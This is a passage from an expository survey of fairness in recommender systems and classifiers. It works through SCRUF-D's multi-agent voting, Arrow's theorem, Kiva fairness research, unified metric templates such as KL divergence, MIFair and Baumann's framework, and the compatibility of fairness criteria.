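Suppose the agent for large loans has an unfairness (1 − fairness) of 0.5 and a compatibility of 0.8, while the agent for neglected sectors has 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.32 and 0.05, so the system picks the large-loan agent with probability 0.32/0.37, or about 86 per cent.

Squaring gives compatibility more influence on the lottery, though Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), who used this formula in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, describe it as a way to discount compatibility. The system rescales the chances to add up to 1, so only the ratio between agents matters, and squaring widens the ratio of the two compatibilities from 1.6 to 2.56. Without squaring, the large-loan agent's chance would be 80 per cent. The rescaling also means that a lender with little interest in any protected loans will still get an agent unless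 every goal is already met.

A voting rule then merges the agent's ranking with the recommender's. Suppose the recommender ranks four loans in the order A, B, C, D, and the agent protects C and D. The agent moves them to the front and otherwise keeps the recommender's order, which gives C, D, A, B. Under the Borda rule, first place earns three points, second two, third one and last none. With a weight of 0.6 for the recommender and 0.4 for the agent, the totals are as follows.

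| Loan | Recommender's points | Agent's points | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

The lender sees A, C, B, D. The protected loan C has overtaken B, and the recommender's favourite is still first.

The finished list is added to the history used to compute the fairness metrics, which changes each agent's chance of being chosen for the next user. In *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2023) give an example with six loans. The first lender is assigned the agent for health loans, which moves a health loan to the top of a list of three. That list has no African loan, so the agent for Africa now has the lowest fairness score, and the lottery picks it for the second lender. An African loan with a predicted score of 0 then replaces a loan with a score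 of 0.3 in third place. By the third lender, every fairness goal is met, so the recommender's list is left unchanged.

Many other methods calculate fair lists for all users in one batch. If the lenders whose lists contain the African loans don't visit that week, nobody sees those loans, however fair the batch was. SCRUF-D instead measures what users have actually received.

### Three definitions at once

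*Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (Aird, All and colleagues, 2023) tested two agents with the same definition of fairness. The 2024 experiment used three agents, each with a different definition. It used data from 4,005 Kiva lenders and 6,040 MovieLens users. Because few people lend to any one borrower, the Kiva data combine similar loans into 2,673 clusters.

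| What the metric measures | Microlending agents | Film agents |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the highest protected item | Loans over $5,000; target 0.5 | Films with a woman as writer or director; first or second place |
| Exposure, adjusted for group size | Loans from countries with low funding rates; higher exposure | Films not in English; same exposure as films in English |
| Share of all recommendations | Loans in sectors with low funding rates; 20% | Films from before 1990; 25% |

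The metric for large loans is the mean reciprocal rank, which divides 1 by the position of the highest-ranked large loan in each list and averages the results. If that loan is in second place on every list, the score is 0.5, which meets the target. The score is also 0.5 if half the lists have a large loan in first place and the others have none, so meeting the target does not guarantee that every lender sees a large loan.

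Aird and colleagues compared three ways of choosing agents. Least Fair picks the agent with the lowest fairness score and ignores compatibility. Lottery is the random draw described above. Weighted includes every agent whose goal is unmet and uses the lottery's probabilities as voting weights.

They combined these with three voting rules: Borda, Copeland and Rescoring. Copeland compares items two at a time, gives an item a point for each comparison it wins, and sorts the items by points. Rescoring uses the recommender's predicted scores and gives each protected item a bonus of 0.5 before weighting. Suppose A, B, C and D have predicted scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the weights are again 0.6 and 0.4. C comes first because its total is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, compared with 0.54 for A. If C's predicted score were 0.4, its total would be 0.44 and it would stay third, behind B's 0.48.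 Borda gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the ranking, which is the same in both.

Aird and colleagues summarised the agents' fairness scores using the equal-score equivalent from the Atkinson index. This value is lower than the plain average when the scores are unequal.

On the microlending data, Rescoring raised this summary above 0.9 without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Borda preserved accuracy fairly well but improved fairness least, and Copeland came between the two on fairness. On the film data, Rescoring and Copeland came close to meeting all three targets. Least Fair produced fair results on microlending but lost more accuracy, as expected of a rule that ignores each lender's preferences. Lottery and Weighted performed about equally well on microlending under Borda and Rescoring, but Lottery lost more accuracy than Weighted on films.

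Least Fair showed another weakness in simulations by Aird, All and colleagues. If one agent's score improves slowly, the rule keeps picking that agent and leaves out the others. The simulated users arrived in blocks with different tastes. Least Fair kept choosing an agent that suited few of the early users, while Weighted divided the weight between both agents and used the early users' interest in the other agent's items.

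### High fairness from a weak recommender

The summary score can be 0.9 even when one goal is unmet. If no agent can score above 1, two of the three could score 1 and the other 0.72. The paper does not report each agent's score, but the 2023 experiment on films did. With Weighted and Rescoring, the summary score was 0.73, although films not in English reached 124 per cent of their target and films by women writers and directors reached only 35 per cent.

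The accuracy result also depends on what SCRUF-D is compared with. The 2024 experiment compared it only with the recommender's own lists. The 2023 experiment, in which two agents shared one definition, also included OFair and MultiFR, which was used in the tests on horror films too. OFair is a re-ranker that treats each protected feature as a kind of variety and builds the list one item at a time.

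| | Microlending: nDCG | Microlending: fairness | Films: nDCG | Films: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.0074 | 0.25 | 0.0331 | 0.27 |
| OFair | 0.0080 | 0.55 | 0.0261 | 0.51 |
| MultiFR | 0.0262 | 0.53 | 0.0076 | 1.38 |
| SCRUF-D (Weighted, Rescoring) | 0.0087 | 1.00 | 0.0318 | 0.73 |

The published tables swap the summary with the plain average in three places, so the fairness figures here follow from the agents' separate scores.

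On films, SCRUF-D did better than OFair on both measures, while MultiFR overshot its targets and lost much accuracy. But on microlending, MultiFR was three times as accurate as SCRUF-D. SCRUF-D's underlying recommender had an nDCG of only 0.0074 on these data, so it had little accuracy to lose. Aird, Farastu and colleagues note that this type of recommender tends to recommend mostly popular items, and they plan to try others. Until someone repeats the microlending test with a stronger recommender, it is weak evidence that fairness to borrowers doesn't make recommendations worse for lenders.

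The 2024 experiment also used a narrow set of goals. It tested three of the seven possible goals for Kiva listed in the 2023 paper, all for groups of loans. It left out two goals for lenders: that no group of them should bear most of the loss of accuracy, and that riskier loans should go to people who tolerate risk. Lenders could well need such protection because, depending on how designers define compatibility, people with narrow, popular tastes may avoid the accuracy lost to fairness and leave it to those with broader tastes. Aird and colleagues call the narrow users "bossy". They also describe their 2024 metrics as somewhat arbitrary, since they had not yet consulted the stakeholders about them.

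SCRUF-D has no agent for an intersectional group unless a designer adds one. The agents for large loans and for underfunded countries could both meet their targets with large loans to borrowers in well-funded countries and small loans to borrowers in underfunded ones. A $10,000 loan to a cooperative in an underfunded country might then never appear. Under Weighted and Rescoring, that loan would get a bonus from each agent, but no metric would track whether lenders saw it. MultiFR requires groups that don't overlap, so the researchers had to give it a separate target for loans with both features. A designer could add an equivalent agent to SCRUF-D, but Aird, All and colleagues expect Kiva to need only five to ten agents in total, and the number of possible intersections soon exceeds that.

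Using different definitions together raises a further problem, because the lottery compares the agents' fairness scores directly, as though 0.67 meant the same on every metric. An agent for large loans scores 0.67 if the highest-ranked large loan is always third, while an agent for neglected sectors scores 0.67 if those sectors get 13.4 per cent of recommendations against a target of 20 per cent. Nothing shows that these shortfalls are equally serious. If the designer raised the second target to 40 per cent, that agent's unfairness would double, and so would its weight in the lottery. Aird, Farastu and colleagues accept that comparability is a fairly strong assumption, though weaker than assuming that fairness is comparable with revenue or relevance.

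### Arrow's theorem

The three voting rules can produce different lists from the same inputs, so a designer may want to know whether one of them is simply the best. For rules that use only rankings, a famous result limits what any of them can do. It takes its name from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Consider rules that turn two or more voters' rankings of at least three items into one collective ranking, whatever rankings the voters submit. Arrow's theorem is that no such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

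- Unanimity: if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No dictator: no voter exists whose ranking prevails whatever the others submit.

Borda and Copeland use only rankings, so the theorem applies to them. Borda violates independence, as we can see by adding two loans, E and F, that the recommender ranks last. If the agent does not protect them, A beats C by 4.2 points to 3.8. If it does, its ranking becomes C, D, E, F, A, B, and C beats A by 3.8 to 3.4, even though neither voter has changed its order of A and C. In practice, the recommender may pass 50 candidates to the agents when users look at only the first ten, so protected items too far down for anyone to see can change which item comes first.

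Copeland can violate the condition on dictators. With one agent, either the recommender or the agent wins every comparison, depending on which has more weight, so no weight produces a compromise. If the recommender has a weight of 0.6 and the agent 0.4, the list stays at A, B, C, D. Reversing the weights produces the agent's list, C, D, A, B. In the 2023 film experiment with only one agent, every setting of the recommender's weight below 1 gave the same result. Adding agents does not help if the recommender has more than half of the total weight, because it still outvotes them all.

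Arrow's theorem allows for any combination of rankings, whereas an agent's ranking in SCRUF-D always follows from the recommender's. With one agent, this restriction does not avoid the theorem's conclusion. Take a rule that satisfies unanimity and independence, and three loans, A, B and C, of which only C is protected. Suppose the rule follows the agent's ranking when the two voters disagree about A and C, but the recommender's when they disagree about B and C. If the recommender ranks the loans A, B, C, the agent ranks them C, A, B. The rule must then put C above A, A above B (because both voters do) and B above C, which no ranking can satisfy. Similar arguments rule out the other mixtures, so the rule must follow the same voter in every disagreement.

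The theorem does not apply to rescoring, because rescoring uses scores. The order of two items depends only on their own scores and bonuses, an item that both voters favour stays ahead, and neither voter dictates the result. But the designer must put predicted relevance and fairness on one scale. With a bonus of 0.5 and weights of 0.6 for relevance and 0.4 for fairness, a protected loan overtakes an unprotected one whose predicted score is up to 0.33 higher. The designer must judge whether 0.33 is too much, since the voting rule does not determine this.

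SCRUF-D also departs from anonymity, a common axiom that requires a rule to treat all voters alike, because the recommender always votes and usually has extra weight. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory to the control of AI. They doubt that anonymity suits AI systems, because these systems affect some stakeholders more than others. If a system gives voters unequal weights, however, someone must justify those weights.

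### What Kiva's staff call fair

Research at Kiva shows how much a designer must decide before the agents can vote. In interviews reported in *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), Kiva employees reasoned about fairness in four ways: by consequences, by equal opportunity, by which borrowers lenders think deserve a loan, and by Kiva's duties to everyone involved.

These approaches conflict. Loans with the greatest effect on borrowers' lives are often riskier, and a lender who isn't repaid has less money to lend again. One employee disagreed that safety and impact are opposed, arguing that $25 in a safe loan can help several borrowers in turn. Equal opportunity can also conflict with lenders' own ideas about who deserves help. Some refuse to fund beauty salons because they don't see the business as important. But lenders may leave if Kiva pushes them too hard towards neglected or risky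 borrowers, and there will then be less money for all borrowers.

Such a conflict arises with gender, because women have historically had less access to finance but are much more likely than men to get funding on Kiva. A designer concerned with opportunity in the world at large might build an agent to promote loans to women, while one concerned with opportunity on the site might build one to promote loans to men. No voting rule can settle which agent to build, because that choice determines which agents vote.

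Smith also reports that Kiva's local lending partners have already paid most of the borrowers who appear on the site. If lenders ignore one of these loans, the borrower still has the money, but the partner has less for future loans. The exposure of individual loans is therefore an indirect measure of the harm. Tracking how fully each partner recovers its money might measure it more directly.

For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) later held workshops where they asked nine Kiva employees from five departments to design measures of fairness. The employees discussed outcomes, how decisions are made and how the site treats people. One suggested rotating loans through the best places, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another asked how much Kiva should "play God" by telling lenders what is fair,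 and proposed letting them choose between Kiva's selection and their own search. A third suspected that lenders favour borrowers with a large, clear photograph of a smiling face.

SCRUF-D could accommodate the rotation with an agent that tracks each loan's exposure. It suits the other two concerns less well, because reordering a list does not improve a borrower's photograph, and a lender who wants to search without guidance may not want any agents to vote.

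Each workshop agreed on three indicators. The most popular were how many lenders become regular users and how often loans get funded when they are about to expire or nearly complete. Neither was among the goals in the 2024 experiment. The staff found it much harder to combine the indicators into an overall assessment, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One staff member proposed giving each indicator a starting weight and adjusting the weights by experiment. SCRUF-D would make such experiments fairly easy.

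No lenders or borrowers took part in the workshops. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues cite privacy rules that prevented them from getting lenders' details, and the practical and ethical difficulty of involving borrowers around the world. Staff who work with borrowers can report borrowers' concerns, but they also answer to an organisation that needs lenders to return. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recommending With, Not For* that the people a recommender affects should help design both the system and its evaluation, instead of serving only as research subjects. Voting could also help with this design work. Bachmann and colleagues point to known methods for choosing a small set of metrics by vote and for setting a numerical threshold, but say that choosing the metrics and threshold together, with guarantees of fairness, is an open problem.

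### Candidates, companies and a regulator

Researchers have begun to extend the idea from goals to the stakeholders themselves. *Fair Agents* (2026), for example, outlines a system in which language models act for different stakeholders and a method such as voting combines their outputs. It treats translating each stakeholder's aims into measurable objectives as a separate research problem.

Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to employment in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, citing SCRUF-D as their inspiration. One agent ranks matches between candidates and jobs by the candidate's skills and preferences, and another ranks them by how well the candidate fits the role. A regulator agent moves matches up or down to protect groups at risk of discrimination. It should choose only among jobs that suit the candidate, so that it cannot improve the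 statistics by recommending unsuitable work.

The regulator agent's influence could depend on the voting rule. Suppose all three agents have equal weight. The candidate and company agents both rank four jobs 1, 2, 3, 4, and the regulator agent ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1. Copeland puts job 1 first, because two of the three agents prefer it to every other job. Borda puts job 2 first, by seven points to six. On a platform that used Copeland, the regulator agent could therefore never change the outcome when the other two agreed.

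Forster and colleagues add a check after the vote. If a fairness metric crosses a critical threshold, the system tries other weights or another voting rule before it releases the list. This would catch some bad results, but it also lets the threshold override the vote, since the system can keep changing the weights or the rule until the list passes. They have not yet tested the framework as a whole.

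SCRUF-D's assumption that agents will not vote strategically would also be harder to defend in job matching. Aird, Farastu and colleagues do not guard against such voting, because one organisation builds all the agents and they are "on the same team". If companies supplied their own agents, they would have a reason to misstate their rankings. In the example with four jobs, a company agent that moved job 2 from second place to last would cut job 2's Borda score from seven points to five and put job 1 back on top.

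## Attempts to write many fairness metrics as one formula

SCRUF-D's lottery compares scores from different metrics as though they shared a scale. A designer might not need that assumption if all the metrics were versions of one formula. Amigó, Deldjoo and colleagues looked for such a formula in *A Unifying and General Account of Fairness Measurement in Recommender Systems*. They started by classifying more than 40 existing metrics and measurement frameworks along five dimensions.

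| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Exposure or effectiveness |
| Stakeholder | Users or items |
| Partition | Two groups, many groups or individuals |
| Display | Predicted ratings, an unordered set or a ranking |
| Criterion | Equal shares, shares by group size, shares by utility, or independence |

Only two of the classified metrics tested whether the kind of item a system shows depends on the kind of user. Both handled only two groups and ignored an item's position in the list.

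### Shares of a total

Amigó and colleagues start with two numbers for each pair of user u and item i. Utility, ψ(u, i), is how useful the item is to the user. Exposure, φ(u, i), is how easily the system lets the user reach it. The product of the two is effectiveness. Dividing each number by the total for all pairs turns it into a share, and adding up the shares within a group x gives the group's share, P(x). The evaluator then chooses a fair share, Q(x), for each group and calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

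D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence is 0 when every group has exactly its fair share, and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits.

In the music service example, women are 20 per cent of the artists, account for 30 per cent of predicted relevance and get 25 per cent of the exposure. The divergence is 0.189 bits if fair shares are equal, 0.011 if they follow group size and 0.009 if they follow relevance. The last two figures are nearly the same, and the formula does not show that women get too much exposure by group size and too little by relevance.

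When the fair shares of n groups are equal, the divergence becomes log n − H(P), where H(P) = −Σ_x P(x) log P(x) is the entropy, which is highest when the shares in P are equal. An existing exposure metric, "inequality in producer exposures", is also based on entropy, so both metrics rank systems in the same order. In the music example, log 2 is 1 bit and the entropy is 0.811 bits, so the divergence is again 0.189 bits.

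Other metrics match the formula less closely. Suppose three suppliers get 0, 50 and 50 per cent of the exposure on one service, and 10, 20 and 70 per cent on another. The first service is more equal by the Gini index (0.33 against 0.40), but less equal by the divergence from equal shares (0.58 bits against 0.43). The formula therefore reproduces the ideal behind many metrics, here equal shares, but replacing those metrics with it could change how systems rank, because measures with the same ideal can order departures from it differently.

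Independence sets no fair share to aim at. For this criterion, Amigó and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another:

I(A; B) = Σ_a Σ_b P(a, b) log [P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))].

Here a is a group of users and b a group of items, though either may also be a single user or item. The value is 0 when each combination's share is the product of the two groups' shares, so a user's group does not help predict which items the system shows them. The choices of benefit and partition give six versions of mutual information, and the choices of benefit, stakeholder and fair share give 12 versions of the divergence, for 18 metrics in all.

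### Artificial and real recommendations

Amigó and colleagues tested their formulas on an invented service with 100 users and 100 items, both divided into groups of 10, 20 and 70. They ranked the items in ten ways, each with a known property. When every user was shown the same popular items, the formulas correctly measured exposure as completely independent of the user's group. Compared with ranking by utility, giving priority to small groups of items brought exposure closer to equal shares (the divergence fell from 0.198 to 0.088) but further from shares proportional to group size (it rose from 0.026 to 0.085). The formulas responded as intended, but this is a modest test because the same researchers designed both the formulas and the rankings.

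Amigó and colleagues used two real datasets, a sample of Netflix ratings and records from CiteULike, a site where researchers save papers. On each, they ran six recommenders, a random ranking and an "oracle" that ranks items by their known utility and so is as accurate as possible. Whether accuracy conflicted with fairness depended on how the fair share of exposure for each group of items was defined. The oracle gave groups almost exactly the share based on their utility, but its divergence from shares based on group size was 0.141 on CiteULike and 1.816 on Netflix. The random ranking's divergence from shares based on group size was 0 on both.

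The paper also concludes that the two neural recommenders, the most accurate of the six, distributed exposure more fairly relative to utility than the older methods. But the figures it quotes come from a column about groups of users. The column about exposure for items contradicts the conclusion, because weighted matrix factorisation, an older method, scored 0.039 and 0.032 on the two datasets, while the neural recommenders scored between 0.171 and 0.237.

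Chance also affects the results for individuals. On CiteULike, the dependence between a user's group and the single papers shown was 0.305 under the random ranking, higher than under any of the six recommenders. A random ranking ignores groups, so all of this dependence is accidental. Mutual information is never negative, so accidental dependences cannot cancel out, and they add up across 16,908 papers with only 4,122 users. Amigó and colleagues attribute a similar result for single users to chance. An evaluator who ignored this effect would conclude that random recommendations are less fair than personalised ones.

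### Everyone's favourite genre

Neither formula shows whether a difference in taste should lead to a difference in recommendations. In the example of horror and romance films, 90 of 100 men prefer horror and 90 of 100 women prefer romance. The table compares four ways to recommend one film to each user, with dependence measured in bits of mutual information.

| Recommendation | Users who get their favourite genre | Dependence between gender and genre | Dependence among users with the same favourite |
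|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's favourite | 100% | 0.53 | 0 |
| Horror for men, romance for women | 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Half of each genre for each sex, matched to taste where possible | 60% | 0 | 0.08 |
| A coin toss for each user | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If all users get their favourite genre, 45 per cent of recommendations are horror films for men, 45 per cent are romance films for women, 5 per cent are romance films for men and 5 per cent are horror films for women. If genre were independent of gender, each share would be 25 per cent, so the mutual information is 0.9 log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.53 bits. The recommendations are therefore unfair by the standard of independence, but perfectly fair by the standard of equal effectiveness, because every user gets a film they want. Calculating mutual information from effectiveness instead of exposure does not resolve this conflict, because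 every recommendation is effective and the result is still 0.53 bits.

A system with zero dependence between gender and genre can give at most 60 per cent of these users their favourite. Someone who believes that advertising taught men and women their tastes might accept that loss, while someone who takes the tastes at face value would not. The first view corresponds to "we're all equal" and the second to "what you see is what you get", and the evaluator has to choose between them before choosing a formula.

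The coin toss has neither kind of dependence and gives men and women equally good recommendations, but it also gives half the users a film they don't want. Because the formulas compare shares of a total, they don't measure a fall in the total, so an evaluator has to report effectiveness separately, as Amigó and colleagues do.

### MIFair

A later template, *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026), includes the last column of the table, which is not one of the 18 metrics. *MIFair* also uses mutual information, but for classifiers. In its version of I(A; B), A lists all of a person's sensitive attributes, and B is a "benefit" calculated from the prediction and the true outcome.

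Changing the benefit, B, changes the definition of fairness. If B is the prediction, the formula measures departures from independence. A weighted sum of its values for people with and without the outcome measures departures from separation. If B is whether the prediction was correct, the formula tests for equal accuracy. Monnier and colleagues do not include sufficiency, although it could be expressed as the mutual information between group and outcome among people with the same prediction. In the film example, the outcome is the user's favourite genre and the prediction is the genre shown. Showing everyone their favourite genre therefore departs from independence by 0.53 bits and from separation by 0.

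Since A can hold several attributes and B can take several values, the same formula covers intersectional groups and more than two outcomes. The designer can also use it in training by multiplying the mutual information by a constant, η, and adding the result to the model's loss. A larger η penalizes dependence more heavily.

One test used American census data to predict who earned over $50,000, with eight groups defined by race, sex and relationship status. With a large enough η, the selection rates of any two groups differed by at most 20 percentage points. That is a loose standard when only a quarter of the people have a high income, because it allows rates of 25 and 5 per cent. In another test, a model classified hair colour in photographs as blond, brown or black. The strongest penalty cut mutual information by 96 per cent and accuracy by at most 9.1 per cent. Training for equal accuracy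 on the census data did not produce the other kinds of fairness. It hardly narrowed the gaps in selection rates, and it widened some gaps among people with high incomes.

Accepting intersectional groups is not the same as protecting them. Mutual information can be rewritten as

I(A; B) = Σ_a P(a) × D(P(B | a)‖P(B)),

which multiplies each group's divergence from the overall population by the group's share of it. Consider again the site that shows a well-paid job to half of its 10,000 users but to none of the 100 in one group. Their exclusion produces about 0.01 bits. The site would get the same score for showing the job to 56 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women, with equal numbers of each. The objection of Himmelreich and colleagues to subgroup fairness, that it sets a lower standard for small groups, applies here too.

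MIFair also lacks a common scale. It notes in a footnote that raw values for different definitions are not generally comparable, yet compares them directly in its results. It reports 0.0037 for independence and 0.0019 for equal accuracy before any correction, and concludes that the model was less biased in accuracy. Dividing each value by the entropy of its benefit would put both between 0 and 1 but would not make equal values equally serious.

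The choice of formula can decide which of two methods looks fairer. Monnier and colleagues compared MIFair with an earlier method that penalises the sum of the gaps between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. At the strongest setting reported, each method did better on the measure it was trained on. MIFair had less mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054), and the earlier method had a smaller sum of gaps (0.081 against 0.191). But the earlier method's accuracy had fallen to 60 per cent at that setting, which is worse than predicting a low income for everyone.

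### Utilities, claims and patterns of justice

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, presents a template that makes the moral choices more explicit. It is a doctoral thesis, and the template comes from joint work that also appeared as Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. An evaluator has to specify four components:

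- Utility: how much each combination of decision and outcome benefits or harms the person concerned.
- Relevant groups: the social groups to compare.
- Claim differentiator: the feature, if any, that gives some people a stronger claim to the benefit than others.
- Pattern of justice: the rule that the groups' average utilities should satisfy.

The evaluator compares E(U | J = j, A = a), the average utility U of members of group a with value j of the claim differentiator J. The three main group criteria all use equality as the pattern and differ as follows.

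| Criterion | What utility depends on | Whom the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The decision | Everyone |
| Separation | The decision | People with the same outcome |
| Sufficiency | The outcome | People with the same decision |

This reading raises questions that are hard to see in the usual formulas. A bank that equalises approval rates among men and women who would repay assumes that only people who repay have a claim to a loan, and it ignores what happens to those who default. Sufficiency in the COMPAS dispute looks even stranger, because a defendant's utility would have to depend on whether they reoffend, given their rating.

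Maximin makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Prioritarianism maximises a total that gives extra weight to the worst-off group, and sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum. Amigó and colleagues' divergence can't express any of the three, because it depends only on the shares of benefit and not on its level.

Baumann illustrates the difference with a cancer drug for patients who have a year to live. On a scale where 0 is a year without symptoms, an untreated patient scores −0.4. A treated patient scores −0.8 with side effects and 0 without them. The hospital treats patients who have more than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding side effects, and fewer patients from a minority group meet that threshold.

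Independence requires the hospital to treat both groups at the same rate. To do so, it might treat a minority patient who has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding side effects, which lowers that patient's expected score from −0.4 to −0.48. It might also refuse to treat a majority patient who has a 70 per cent chance, which lowers that patient's expected score from −0.24 to −0.4. Both groups are then worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Maximin avoids this because it never requires the hospital to treat minority patients who would be better off untreated.

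The conclusion depends on the utilities. If side effects scored −0.5 instead of −0.8, treatment would help anyone with more than a 20 per cent chance of avoiding them. The same minority patient's expected score with treatment would then be −0.3, which is better than without it, and equalising treatment rates by treating more minority patients would help the group. The template makes the score for side effects explicit, but the hospital still has to obtain it, and patients may disagree about how bad the side effects are.

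### Agents and resources

*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) offers a more general notation. A metamodel is a model for building other models, and this one describes a situation by its agents (A), its resources (R) and the attributes of each, such as what an agent needs or what a resource is worth. An outcome is a set of pairs recording which agent receives which resource. A fairness measure is any function that gives each outcome a number from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair).

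Equality, for instance, scores 1 if all agents receive resources of the same total value. Equity scores 1 if all agents receive at least what they need, and strict equity scores 1 if they receive exactly what they need. The same notation covers group fairness, individual fairness and the Gini index. In a recommender, the agents could be users and the resources films. Since an outcome does not record positions in a list, the designer would have to treat each combination of film and position as a separate resource.

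Mendez and Kampik apply the notation to Australia's child care subsidy. Dividing the budget for the last quarter of 2024 equally among families gives each family 1,275 Australian dollars a month, while dividing it equally among children gives 896 dollars per child. A family with three children would get 1,275 dollars under the first division and 2,688 under the second. Both divisions satisfy equality. To use the notation, the designer must state whether the agents are families or children, but the notation doesn't determine which choice is right.

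Equity depends even more on the designer's choices. Mendez and Kampik take each family's need from the government's own scale, which reduces the subsidy as income rises, so a subsidy that follows the scale meets every family's need by definition. Any outcome satisfies strict equity if the designer defines each agent's need as whatever that agent received. Mendez and Kampik prove a version of this by showing that equality is strict equity with every agent's need set to the amount that one of them received.

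A common notation also makes errors easier to find. The metamodel includes the Theil index, an economic measure of inequality equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal shares, in natural logarithms. Mendez and Kampik subtract it from 1 to obtain a fairness score, but with n agents the index can reach ln n, which exceeds 1 when n is at least 3. In one of their examples, four of six households receive nothing and the other two receive 5,000 and 10,000 euros. The Gini-based score is 0.28, but the Theil-based score would be −0.16, which the metamodel does not allow. Dividing the index by ln n before subtracting it would correct this.

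Their proof that group fairness prevents envy between people who differ only in a protected attribute also fails. In the paper's own example, a bank approves two of three loan applications in each of two groups, so group fairness holds. But the bank rejects Carol and accepts Eve, who differs from Carol only in the protected attribute, so Carol has reason to envy Eve.

The metamodel comes with Tiles, open-source software that builds a measure from small blocks, such as one that lists the agents and one that tests whether their totals are equal. The software checks that each block receives the right type of input, but this check cannot detect an unsuitable definition of need.

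### What a common formula leaves open

These templates make a metric's assumptions easier to see. Two evaluators who disagree about a recommender can use them to check whether they chose different groups, benefits or fair shares. The classification by Amigó and colleagues also shows combinations that nobody had measured, such as whether the effectiveness of recommendations, not just exposure, is independent of the user's group.

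None of the templates has a rule for choosing its settings. Baumann's comes closest because it requires a moral reason for each component, but people can give different reasons and reach opposite decisions about the same patients. Showing that a system can satisfy two definitions also requires a separate proof, even when both are written in the same notation.

Amigó and colleagues hope to find a single measure that ensures the highest possible fairness on all their metrics, even if recommendations become less effective. They suggest multivariate entropy, which extends entropy to several variables, but have not tested it. Even if it works, it cannot make every metric perfect. On the music service, equal shares require women's songs to get 50 per cent of the exposure, but shares based on group size require them to get 20 per cent.

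## Which definitions can hold together, and whether any list is complete

Even in a shared notation, the relationship between two fairness definitions can mean any of four things:

- Implication: every system that meets one definition also meets the other.
- Compatibility: some system meets both.
- Trade-off: reducing the violation of one increases the violation of the other, at some rate.
- Moral priority: one definition matters more than the other in a given setting.

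Separation, for example, implies equal opportunity, which requires only that people with the outcome have the same chance of a positive decision in every group. Monnier and colleagues show that when one of their mutual-information metrics is zero, the corresponding classical criterion holds. The impossibility theorems from the COMPAS dispute concern whether definitions can hold together, and the accounting identity describes a trade-off.

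Trade-offs in experiments can be less regular than in theory. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) varied the weights on individual fairness and intersectional group fairness across four datasets. Improving one often made the other worse. In a few cases, including on the COMPAS dataset, raising an already high weight on group fairness made both worse, so lowering it from there could improve both.

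None of the other relationships determines which definition has moral priority. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, discuss a bank that must choose between equal approval rates and equal false positive rates. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, equalising approval rates sometimes gave a disadvantaged group many loans that its members could not repay, and the harm from defaults outweighed the benefit of wider access. Such harm is a reason to prefer one metric over the other, but a table of compatible metrics would not show it.

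### Criteria as equations

Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, turned compatibility into a question of algebra. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, a table of correct and wrong predictions has eight cells, four per group. On the job site described earlier, the job suits 50 of 100 younger users and 35 of 100 older ones. The site cannot change those totals, so only four numbers are free: T₁ and T₂, the suitable younger and older users who see the job, and F₁ and F₂, the unsuitable ones who see it. Each criterion is then an equation:

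- Independence: T₁ + F₁ = T₂ + F₂
- Equal opportunity: T₁/50 = T₂/35
- Predictive parity: T₁F₂ = T₂F₁

The equations for independence and equal opportunity are linear, but the one for predictive parity is quadratic because it contains products of unknowns. A set of criteria is compatible if its equations have a solution in which no cell is negative.

Calibration is especially restrictive. Suppose the site gives every user a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and each score must be accurate within each group. The average score in each group then matches the base rate only if exactly 50 younger users and 25 older users get the high score. Kim and colleagues proved that calibration with two given scores always fixes all eight cells in this way, so any further criterion holds only under special conditions. Equal opportunity, for instance, requires either equal base rates or a low score of exactly 0,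 which no suitable user would get.

Kim and colleagues also plot the best attainable accuracy against the fairness violation a designer permits. On American census data, accuracy relative to the best possible classifier begins to fall only when the permitted violation of separation drops below 0.01 on their scale. The curves also show which criteria can be added to others without reducing accuracy further. Some have no effect because the others already imply them. For example, separation already requires equal false positive rates, so adding that criterion changes nothing.

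The paper reports that requiring both separation and independence reduced the best attainable accuracy by over 60 per cent on two artificial datasets. That figure is too high, because a system that predicts the more common outcome for everyone meets both criteria and is right at least half the time, so the fall cannot exceed 50 per cent.

### Twelve largest sets

Defrance and De Bie (2023) used similar equations to find which of seven common criteria can hold together. The criteria were independence, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, predictive parity, equal accuracy, and two less familiar ones, equal false omission rates and treatment equality. Equal false omission rates require that, among people with a negative decision, the same share of each group has the outcome. Treatment equality requires each group to have the same ratio of false negatives to false positives.

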